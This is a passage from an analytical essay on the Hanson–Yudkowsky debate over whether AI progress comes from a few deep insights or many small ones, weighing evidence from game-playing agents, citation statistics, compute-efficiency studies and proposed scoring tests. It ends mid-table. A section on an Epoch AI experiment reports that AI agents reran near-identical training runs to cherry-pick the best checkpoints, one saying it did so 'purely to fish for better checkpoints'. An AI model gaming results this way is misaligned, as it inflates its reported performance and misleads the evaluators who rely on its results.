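Human play also guided the agents after that. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's paper on AlphaStar, explains that the agents received a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which to construct buildings. Training also discouraged them from playing too differently from people. This helped most at the start of a game, when there is little fighting to show whether a choice was good. Imitation alone put AlphaStar in the top 16 percent of players,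 and the final version was in the top 0.15 percent, according to The Register (2019).

1a3orn is wrong about Dota 2. OpenAI (2018) stated that its system, OpenAI Five, started with random parameters and used "no human data", including recordings of human games. It played the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day. At first its characters wandered aimlessly, but within days they were using basic human strategies.

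*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes training in which the agent played its latest version in 80 percent of games and older versions in the rest. In April 2019 the agent beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

However, people gave OpenAI Five a good deal of knowledge in other ways. They wrote rules by hand for which items the characters bought and in what order. The team also used its knowledge of the game to design a reward that gave points for things like collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues found these extra signals important for successful training. In an earlier test on a one-on-one version of the game, OpenAI rewarded an agent only for winning. That agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, well below OpenAI's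 best bot.

Perhaps 1a3orn had this sort of help in mind, but "human data" normally means records of what people did. More accurately, AlphaStar used human games, while OpenAI Five used a few human rules and a reward designed by people who knew the game. That makes the two games weaker evidence for Hanson than 1a3orn thought. The correction doesn't change the overall score much, since 1a3orn put far more weight on language models.

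OpenAI Five isn't much of a success for deep insights either. OpenAI had expected to need fundamental advances and found that a scaled-up version of an existing algorithm was enough. The system used an enormous amount of compute instead of human examples. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), this can work because a system that learns from a fixed set of examples can only be as good as those examples, while in self-play the data gets better as the agent does.

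Self-play needs a fast simulation and a clear way to tell who won, and most real-world tasks have neither. Hanson responded to the news about AlphaGo Zero by saying he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content, and he could say the same about OpenAI Five. That's a fair reply, but it means that any result in a game can provide little evidence against his view.

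The labs now train language models roughly the way DeepMind trained AlphaStar. The model first learns to imitate human writing and then improves through reinforcement learning. In September 2026, Forethought argued that once an AI passes human level, it will have no more human examples to learn from and will have to make better data itself. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data. If that is right, Hanson's content matters most while AI is approaching human ability, and he has much less reason to expect AI to slow down after that.

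## Few large gains or many small ones

In 2008, Hanson suggested that insights follow something like a power law, which fits both his view and Yudkowsky's. Most insights in a power law are small, as Hanson expected, but a few large ones may still account for most of the total, as Yudkowsky expected.

Suppose researchers rank 100 ideas by how much each one helped. Because gains multiply, an idea's size is measured by the logarithm of its gain, so an idea that cuts compute by a factor of 100 counts as twice as large as one that cuts it by a factor of 10. The table gives the shares of the total gain if size falls slowly, moderately or quickly with an idea's rank, k.

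| Size of the idea at rank k | Largest idea | Largest two | Smallest 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/√k | 5% | 9% | 73% |
| Proportional to 1/k | 19% | 29% | 44% |
| Proportional to 1/k² | 61% | 76% | 5% |

In every row, the idea at rank 50 is at most about a seventh as large as the biggest one. A list of the ideas behind a model will therefore contain mostly small ones whichever row is right, so Altman's hundreds of small wins are consistent with all three. To choose between the rows, a scorer needs the concentration share, the fraction of the total logarithmic gain that comes from the largest one or two ideas.

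### AlphaGo Zero

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The original AlphaGo learned partly from expert games, and it used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, learned only by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level after three days.

Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero favored his side of the debate with Hanson. People had spent centuries building up knowledge of Go, and DeepMind got a stronger player by discarding all of it. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to believe that this kind of knowledge would prevent rapid gains. He also emphasized that within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than anyone, and that no program had needed to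 improve itself. He admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against such fast progress.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He doubted it was anywhere near the last one needed, since programmers solve most real problems by combining tools in very complicated ways.

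In March 2018 he added a statistical argument. One enormous earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes of each size happen, and he thought the same was true of one big gain in AI. Two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

This is right only if the earlier estimate allowed for an event that large. Suppose one person thinks 1 advance in 100 is at least 100 times the minimum size, and another thinks only 1 in 10,000 is. Over 100 advances, the chance of seeing at least one that big is 63 percent under the first person's estimate and 1 percent under the second's, so seeing one favors the first estimate by about 63 to 1. Seeing an advance at least 10 times the minimum size is much weaker evidence. If the two people put the chance that an advance is that big at 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, learning that at least one of the 100 advances was that big favors the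 first person's estimate by less than 2 to 1.

So it matters how big a jump AlphaGo Zero was. Christiano later estimated that its successor, AlphaZero, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go programs, and noted that hardly anyone had invested much in Go before DeepMind. Yudkowsky worried that people could always find a measure in hindsight that made progress seem smooth. The worry is reasonable, although Christiano's graph of the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

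It's also unclear whether AlphaGo Zero was one idea. Yudkowsky himself thought that other labs couldn't copy it because Google had special chips, or because DeepMind was unusually good at using existing ideas such as residual networks, or both. Some of the jump therefore came from compute and some from residual networks, which Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft developed.

Hanson's offer to take two jumps more seriously has a similar problem. A commenter on his reply called AlphaGo Zero the third or fourth data point, because neural networks had already transformed image recognition and Atari play. But if those successes all came from the same underlying idea, they are one jump rather than several.

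### The citation test

In the same month as the earthquake argument, Hanson proposed a way to check whether AI research is unusually "lumpy", his word for progress that comes in a few big pieces. Researchers generally cite a big advance more than a small one. If AI progress were lumpier than progress in other fields, citations should also be spread less evenly among AI papers.

Some fields cite much more than others, so a fair comparison divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Hanson relied on a then-recent finding in *Science* that this adjustment makes the citation distributions of most disciplines nearly identical. They are close to lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the citation count follows a bell curve. He expected recent machine learning to have about the same distribution.

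He made a stronger claim in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that researches the future of AI. He said that citations aren't very lumpy in any field, because the few most-cited papers get a relatively small fraction of the total. This looks wrong for computer science. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) reports that 7 percent of journal articles received more than half of all citations to journal articles, and that the equivalent figure for conference papers was 3 percent.

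Citations to AI papers are also very unequal. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports that half of the 1,046 papers at a Brazilian AI conference had two citations or fewer, while the top 1 percent, about ten papers, had 27 percent of the total. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that a handful of papers dominate in machine learning and computer vision, including the transformer paper with over 20,000 citations. It also fits a power law to each subfield and gets a much larger constant for those two, but that constant probably also rises when a subfield has more papers and citations. None of these figures compares recent machine learning with other fields after dividing citations by the average, so they don't settle Hanson's test.

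Even a clean result might not mean much, because citations may follow the rank of an advance rather than its size. Hanson raised this possibility soon after proposing the test, though he thought it would be surprising and wanted clear evidence for it. If people cite by rank, two fields will have the same citation curve even if the best paper is worth twice the second-best in one field and a thousand times as much in the other.

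Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2014), in *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals*, found that citation counts for individual universities and journals also follow a common curve after the same kind of rescaling, although their averages differ widely. This is some indirect evidence that the shape comes from how people cite, which seems more likely than all those universities having the same mixture of large and small advances.

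*Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (2023) goes further. It shows that chance alone can give a few papers far more citations than the rest, and concludes that citation counts can't indicate a paper's quality. That conclusion seems too strong, since the transformer paper surely got some of its citations by being useful.

The curves may also be less alike than they look among the top papers, which are the part of the curve the debate is about. *Article's Scientific Prestige* (2022) compares 254 subjects and finds distributions that look similar at first glance. But the average tail index, which is lower when the top papers dominate more, varied from 1.43 to 1.88 between 1990 and 2015. The top 1 percent of papers would get about half of the citations that go to the top 10 percent at an index of 1.43, and about a third at 1.88.

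Some of Hanson's readers objected that companies keep their most important work secret, so nobody can cite it. Hanson answered that people who call machine learning lumpy point to published results. This was a good answer in 2018, but it is weaker now that labs publish so little about their best models.

*Lumpiness*, a wiki page on Hanson's use of the word, raises the more basic objection that power laws are already lumpy, so perhaps a foom needs only ordinary unevenness. If so, one team could still get far ahead even if AI passed Hanson's test. Hanson could reply that ordinary unevenness hasn't let one team overtake the world in any other field. The argument would then shift from the size of ideas to what is special about AI.

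### How much the transformer contributed

Compute-equivalent gains suit the question better than citations because they measure how much each idea contributed. The concentration share is the logarithm of the largest idea's gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's share at about 20 percent, but the figures from Gundlach and colleagues imply a very different share.

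| Gain from the largest ideas | Total gain | Concentration share |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 7 (Ho) | 20,000 (Ho, rounded) | 20% |
| Transformer, 352 (Gundlach) | 22,000 (Ho) | 59% |
| Transformer, 352 (Gundlach) | 3,360 (Gundlach) | 72% |
| Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, 352 × 3.7 (Gundlach) | 3,360 (Gundlach) | 88% |

A share of 20 percent is close to the one in the 1/k row of the earlier table, where there are a few large ideas and many small ones that matter collectively. A share of 72 percent is higher than the one in the 1/k² row, where the small ideas hardly matter.

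Most of the difference comes from the size of the transformer's gain. Ho and colleagues give it a single value, while Gundlach and colleagues let it grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a gain of about 77 for a modern transformer at 2017 budgets. Their figure of 352 is for the change of architecture alone at their 2023 budget. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their 20 percent could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute well.

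The choice of total matters less, but it still affects the result. The 3,360 includes only ideas that Gundlach and colleagues tested, calculated or took from other papers. The 22,000 is 6.5 times as large, and they suggest that the missing gains could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or a long tail of ideas outside their analysis. Hanson said a long tail of small ideas was important, and leaving it out makes progress look more concentrated than it was. The 59 percent allows for it, but only by combining two studies that measured progress in different ways.

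The transformer's 72 percent share varies less than the total gain it is calculated from. Gundlach and colleagues give a range of 485 to 35,860 for the total. Across that range, the share goes only from about 64 to 78 percent if the other gains stay the same, because a larger gain from the transformer also raises the total. The share would fall much further if the transformer's advantage stopped growing somewhere between the small experiments and the large runs.

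All of these shares treat the transformer as one idea, but it combined attention to earlier tokens with residual connections and other previously published parts. Dividing the 352-fold gain equally among three insights would credit each with about a 7-fold gain. The largest idea's share of the logarithmic total would drop from 72 to 24 percent, even though the facts about training would be the same.

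Even the small improvements differ in size. In the ablations on a small transformer, moving the normalization and switching to the AdamW optimizer account for over 60 percent of the combined logarithmic gain from six changes, ignoring overlap between them. One of Hanson's readers mentioned a similar case from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program gained about 400 Elo points in its last year. Two changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were worth less. Elo ratings are already logarithmic, so the points can be added, and the two largest changes account for around 40 percent of the gain.

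Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress consists of long periods of refinement separated by rare changes of architecture, and that future progress may depend on finding new architectures. Their evidence about past progress is fairly good, but a forecast based on one change of architecture has the same weakness that Hanson saw in the argument from AlphaGo Zero.

A high concentration share also doesn't mean that the inventors got far ahead. The transformer may have been worth more than all the other ideas together, but Google researchers published it in 2017, and other labs could use it almost immediately. OpenAI used it to build GPT-3.

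### Algorithms outside machine learning

Ordinary computer algorithms have a longer history and clearer measurements. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the algorithms for one problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly as the problem got bigger.

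The average algorithm family had only 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm. Almost half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. For example, arranging a search tree so that lookups are as fast as possible first took exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to time proportional to the cube of the problem's size, and in the same year two other researchers made it roughly proportional to the size itself. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth improvement of hardware with the "large, but infrequent improvements" in algorithms.

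This seems to support Yudkowsky, but the method excludes most small improvements by definition, such as a change that makes a program 30 percent faster at every size. The average family has eight algorithms, most of which don't qualify as improvements, though some of those may have been useful in practice. Many of these problems also have a best possible algorithm, and large improvements must stop once it is found. Nobody knows of a similar limit for training language models.

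The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, and gains from algorithms outside neural networks can too. For the problem of finding the nearest point in a set, better algorithms improved performance by a factor of 15 with 100 points and about 4 million with 100 million points.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. On average, such jumps supplied 16 percent of the logarithmic progress in a trend. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the figure for technology in general is probably lower.

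This supports Hanson's view that large jumps are unusual and contribute a minority of progress. Neither AlexNet nor any chess program between 1984 and 2018 produced a jump of more than ten years' progress, although AlexNet's baseline was only two years of competition results. Christiano's estimate would put AlphaZero right at the ten-year threshold.

The exceptions can be huge. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how explosives went from about half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They depended on newly discovered physics, the sort of deep insight Yudkowsky had in mind, but also on an enormous project.

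A jump in performance doesn't always come from a large idea, though. Early airplanes steadily gained speed and range, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly the whole way. When one did in 1919, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. *Lumpiness* likewise argues that many small insights in AI could have little effect until the last one completes something that works.

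Money can also produce a jump. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Grace could find little reason for this except that its engineer thought it was a good idea. The ship lost money for years. A graph of ship sizes would show a large jump without a comparable advance in knowledge, and a graph of AI performance could show the same pattern after one lab pays for a much larger training run.

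Electronic components also tend to improve in bursts. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tracked 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counted an advance whenever the best products beat the previous record by at least 26 percent. In the three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79 percent of the logarithmic gain on average. But the method makes a high figure likely, because every period starts with a year chosen for its large gain. The figure also doesn't show how many ideas went into the improvements, only when they happened.

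### Records in AI and other contests

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examines how often people set new records in nine areas, including superconductors, Formula 1 racing and 385 AI tasks. In all nine, records came in clusters with long gaps between them. They also came more often than they would if every attempt were a random draw from the same distribution. In that case, 1,000 attempts would produce about 7 records and a million attempts only about 14.

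Yin and Wang explain the pattern with a model in which each attempt is either radical, replacing every component of a solution, or incremental, changing one component of the best solution so far. After a success, people move on to the next component, so one record tends to lead to several more.

The model predicts nearly the same pattern for almost any mixture of radical and incremental attempts, so we can't tell from the pattern how common radical ideas are, or conclude that Yudkowsky and Hanson are each half right. The analysis also counts records without measuring their size, so a record that improves a benchmark by a thousandth of a point counts as much as AlexNet's.

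The study is more informative about who gets ahead. In programming contests where everyone could see the best solution, contestants set about 2.3 times as many records as in comparable periods when solutions were secret. In data-science contests with secret solutions, the record holder kept breaking the record at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts so far. Hanson expected many small insights to keep competitors close together because insights leak. These contests suggest small improvements can also keep one team in front, as long as it can hide its best solution.

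## Tests that would settle the claim

Published experiments already provide most of what is needed to score the debate fairly. Scorers would have to agree on a procedure before seeing the answer, then check the result with tests that don't depend on compute-equivalent gains.

### A scoring procedure

The claim first has to be specific enough that evidence could show either side to be wrong. "Progress came from a few deep insights" is too vague because it mixes up the four claims that 1a3orn separated. A better version would be: "Since 2012, the two largest ideas have supplied at least half of the logarithmic reduction in the compute needed to reach a given loss." Claims about the number of inventors and the simplicity of the design would need separate sentences.

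The sentence also has to name the measure of performance. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Someone who scored progress only by pretraining loss would give the reinforcement learning no credit.

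The next step is to count something as one idea if researchers can remove it alone and restore what people used before. Whether Pearl's book holds one insight or three then depends on how many of its parts can be removed separately. "Scaling works" scores zero as advice to use more compute, because there is nothing to remove when compute is held fixed. Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute does get a score, because a lab can go back to Kaplan's rule and measure how much worse the results are. Anyone who thinks scaling was the biggest insight would have to state that insight differently for it to score.

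The rule lets in some odd things. In the public contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly, contestants once gained 9 percent in speed by installing a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Counting FLOP instead of minutes would exclude most gains of that kind. The contest is still useful because it records how much each change sped up training at the time. *An apple picking model for AI R and D*, a post on LessWrong, lists the Muon optimizer among the contest's deep contributions. Muon cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a speedup of only 1.26 times.

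Ideas overlap, so removing them one at a time can give misleading totals. Testing every combination would be thorough, but ten ideas have 1,024 combinations. A compromise that needs fewer tests is to measure each idea's effect twice, once by removing it from the newest system and once by adding it to the oldest. If the two results are close, the order of counting hardly matters for that idea.

Scorers then have to fix the amount of compute and the baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the 2026 methods appear to reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. But if the company runs the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods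 could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, a factor of 2.5. The rest of the apparent gain came from using the 2026 methods in a bigger run.

For each historical idea, scorers should report the gain at the budget people had when the idea appeared and the gain at a leading lab's budget today. The first gain matters for Yudkowsky's basement scenario.

The test should also specify the baseline's date. When Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, they used a single-layer LSTM based on good practice from 2017 and left out later variants. They also turned off dropout, which made the LSTM considerably better. A later variant might have narrowed the gap, but nobody could have used it in 2017. A sensible baseline is the best version that existed just before the new idea, tuned as carefully as the new one, since a poor learning rate can produce a false twofold gain.

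Next, scorers have to choose the threshold for "deep" before they see the measurements. Otherwise they can adjust it until the ideas they already admire qualify, and the experiments on hindsight suggest they wouldn't notice. A factor of 10 at frontier compute is a reasonable choice. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, so a factor of 10 equals around 20 months of that growth, while a factor of 2 equals only 6 months.

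The tests also need a number for "frontier compute." At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the transformer passes with an estimated gain of 352, while Chinchilla's rule fails with an estimated gain of 3.7. At 10^24 FLOP, Chinchilla's rule passes with a gain of about 18. Mixtures of experts could pass or fail, because estimates of their gain range from 2 to 20.

Finally, scorers should report the concentration share along with the count. Two scorers can agree that only one idea passed the threshold and still disagree about whether it supplied a fifth of the progress or nearly three-quarters, roughly the range of published figures for the transformer.

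That range is wide mostly because nobody knows whether the transformer's advantage keeps growing far beyond the small models in the experiments. Training a larger LSTM to find out wouldn't cost much. If the fitted curves hold, an LSTM trained with 10^21 FLOP should do no better than a transformer trained with less than a hundredth as much compute. If the advantage instead levels off near 29, the largest measured value, the LSTM should match a transformer trained with about 1/29 as much.

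An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed does 10^21 FLOP in about 700 hours. LSTMs use chips poorly because they read one token at a time, so 3,500 hours may be more realistic. At $3 an hour, one run would cost around $10,000, and perhaps several times as much with proper tuning, which is very cheap for settling a large part of an 18-year-old argument.

### Old methods on new machines

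A scorer can also compare ideas with hardware directly by running old methods on new machines and new methods on old machines. In 2020 Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider did this with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no conditions at once. According to Ho and colleagues, the three ran 2019 solvers on revived hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on a 2019 machine. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms had helped about as much as twenty years of better chips.

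Ho and colleagues also cite a comparison of programs for linear optimization, which companies use for jobs such as scheduling. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made these programs 9 times faster, and 50 times faster on harder problems in which some of the answers must be whole numbers. Better hardware made the programs another 20 times faster on both kinds of problem. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42 percent of the total speedup on the easier problems and 57 percent on the harder ones.

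These results count somewhat against Hanson's view that successes mostly come from running old methods on cheaper hardware, although neither field is much like machine learning. They don't show how many ideas made the solvers faster. A swap separates the effect of better methods from the effect of better machines, but fifty small improvements to the methods would give the same result as one large one.

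In 2022, Andrej Karpathy did half of a swap for neural networks by rebuilding a 1989 network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. Training the old version for longer barely improved it, but he cut the error rate by 60 percent by using modern methods on a network of the same size.

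So new methods helped this network in a way that faster hardware couldn't. But the gain came from several changes, including a different loss function, a newer optimizer and better ways to stop the network from memorizing its examples. Karpathy also kept the network at its 1989 size, so the test left out the main benefit of new hardware, which is that it can train larger networks.

For language models, part of the swap has already been done, by training a new method with an old amount of compute. AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train in 2012, and the transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained used no more than that, so a lab in 2012 would have had enough compute to train them. These transformers needed about 8 to 29 times less compute than LSTMs. Nobody has yet run the opposite test, training an LSTM with a modern amount of compute.

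The most complete swap experiment so far varies data instead of hardware. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven years of recipes with seven years of text and found that the newer text helped much more than the newer recipes. Also varying compute would show whether newer text still helps more in larger models.

Another test compares labs instead of years. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, allowing for each model's developer and release date. Training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier. Some developers were clearly more efficient than others, but their efficiency mattered more away from the frontier.

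This comparison is good evidence against the idea that leading labs were ahead because of secret insights, at least in those years, but much weaker evidence about how large the insights were. Nearly all 809 models are transformers, and an idea that every lab uses can't explain why one lab is ahead of another. The comparison would look the same even if the transformer had been worth a factor of a million.

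### How short a program can be

Yudkowsky expected a finished mind to have a compact design. One test is to find the shortest program that reproduces a known result. Karpathy's 200-line program isn't a fair candidate because it trains only a tiny GPT. His nanochat, which matches GPT-2, is a better one. It was about 8,000 lines long when he released it, including a chat interface. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, training it to match GPT-2 takes three hours on a machine with eight H100s. OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 on 32 of Google's chips for a week.

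In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) makes a similar point about the newest models. He writes that modern AI may look from a distance like a diverse set of techniques for particular abilities, but that these techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

Someone could easily cheat on this test with a short program that calls an enormous library or trains on text that a much bigger model wrote or selected. The rules should fix the score and the compute, and state which libraries and data are allowed. The result depends most on how the rules treat data. If the test measures only code, Yudkowsky wins because nanochat is tiny. If the training text also counts toward the length, the total runs to billions of tokens, and nearly all of it is content in Hanson's sense.

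Even a clear win would be evidence about the design, not the number of insights behind it, so simplicity should be scored separately.

### Forecasts made in advance

Hindsight can't affect a forecast written down before the outcome. The reader of 1a3orn's post who put the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3 at "0 to 2 concrete insights" made that estimate part of a bet in 2023. The reader expected that within two or three years some system would match GPT-4's performance and compute efficiency with extremely simple source code and few clever hacks, and that it would differ from GPT-3 by only those zero to two insights.

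The part about performance came true. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for instance, which anyone can download, did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests of reasoning in August 2025. The rest is harder to judge because OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, so there is no official figure for its efficiency. OpenAI also released the code that runs gpt-oss but not the code that trained it, and most of the hacks would be in the training code.

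If every change counts as an insight, Raschka's list of seven changes since GPT-2 is already too long. With a threshold of 10, the main candidates after GPT-3 are Chinchilla's rule, mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning for reasoning. All three pass on the highest estimates and none pass on the lowest, so the bet could easily turn out right, but nobody can tell until the measurements improve.

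Another commenter made a prediction market for the claim, titled "GPT-4 performance and compute efficiency from a simple architecture before 2026". The title leaves out the part about insights, so either result would be evidence only about whether the design was simple. Hanson and Yudkowsky could both accept either result without changing their minds about the number of insights.

A more useful forecast would follow the scoring procedure. One example is "By the end of 2028, someone will publish a single change that cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed loss by a factor of 10 at 10^24 FLOP, compared with a well-tuned baseline from 2026." Suppose a follower of Yudkowsky gives this a 60 percent chance and a follower of Hanson gives it 15 percent. The odds would shift toward Yudkowsky by 4 to 1 (0.60/0.15) if it happens, and toward Hanson by about 2 to 1 (0.85/0.40) if it doesn't. A few such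 forecasts would soon provide more evidence than rereading the 2008 debate has.

Existing forecasts are mostly too vague to settle the claim. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. But "could" is compatible with any outcome, and a burst might be one huge idea or a hundred small ones. Yudkowsky's side has no better record. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that when OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

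### Asking models to invent a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test in which AI agents tried to match an idea that people had already found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a way of training a language model further that would beat a strong existing baseline. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

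Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time. A scorer who hadn't fixed the time budget would have given Sol more than twice the credit. Epoch AI put Fable 5 at 2 percent, and Owen and Bye treat its method as no improvement.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If scores vary randomly, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a useless method can look like a discovery. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing the reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Human researchers can do this too, and a scoring procedure should fix the number of runs for both the old and new methods.

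The test meets several of the procedure's requirements, since SDPO is one named change with a fixed baseline and a fixed budget. But the percentages are shares of an improvement in score and don't measure how much compute SDPO saves. SDPO might be a deep insight or a modest trick, and the significance of 15 percent of its gain depends on which it is.

The agents' failure suggests that plenty of compute and a lot of trial and error aren't enough to produce a good idea on demand, which fits Yudkowsky's view that insight is a separate ingredient. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found much the same in its experiment with these models and Kimi K3. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled ones already in the literature.

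Newer models' results fit Hanson's view better. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, yet neither fully solved the task. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. If knowing the idea isn't enough, much of its value may lie in the small details needed to make it work.

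This evidence covers only a few models and one idea. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so the result may soon be out of date. We would learn more about the old debate if someone repeated the experiment with many past ideas of known size, using models trained only on text from before each idea appeared. If agents found all the small ideas and none of the large ones, that would be real evidence that deep insights differ in kind from smaller ones.

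### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

The second case from 2026 looks at first like a great success for deep insights. OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, which are models that have not yet had reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain, writing for the AI testing group METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. At the new rate, loss falls more in nine months than it did in four years at the old rate. A fall of 0.156 raises the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token by about 17 percent (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17).

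The procedure can't score this without a record of what changed and how much compute each model used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. A graph plotted by date would show the same line whether the progress came from one brilliant idea, fifty ordinary ones or a much larger compute budget.

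In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for the ordinary explanation. gw says it is common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and then used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more exciting explanation has to be more convincing than this one.

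Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. We would expect a long flat stretch followed by a steep drop from either a delay or a breakthrough, so we can't tell which happened from the shape of the curve.

Some of the break could come from the measurement. OpenAI has said its sample of held-out data is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If it didn't correct for this, and the new tokens are longer and so harder to predict, the graph would understate some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the contrast with 2026.

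The test text is also code, so a lab that raised the share of code in its training text would probably get a model that predicts the lab's own codebase better, with no new insight into learning. Raschka gives that share as an example of the rather boring work that may still bring gains.

Other measures don't show the same jump. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records of progress on seven problems, including image recognition, file compression, chess and the contest to train a small GPT-2. None showed a clear acceleration by August 2026. In a later note, summarized in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tries to explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend when two broad capability indexes don't. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so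 better prediction doesn't turn into better answers at a constant rate.

Anthropic has since published a loss curve of its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. We can't tell from either company's curve which ideas produced it. OpenAI's figures would be useful for the old debate only if the company published each model's compute and trained a small series of models with its early-2025 methods and another with its current ones. Removing the changes one at a time would then show whether one or two of them accounted for most of the improvement.

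### Present results

| Test | Present result | Side it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Removing ideas at fixed compute | One or two ideas pass a threshold of 10 by 2023, if the transformer's advantage keeps growing with scale | Yudkowsky, tentatively |
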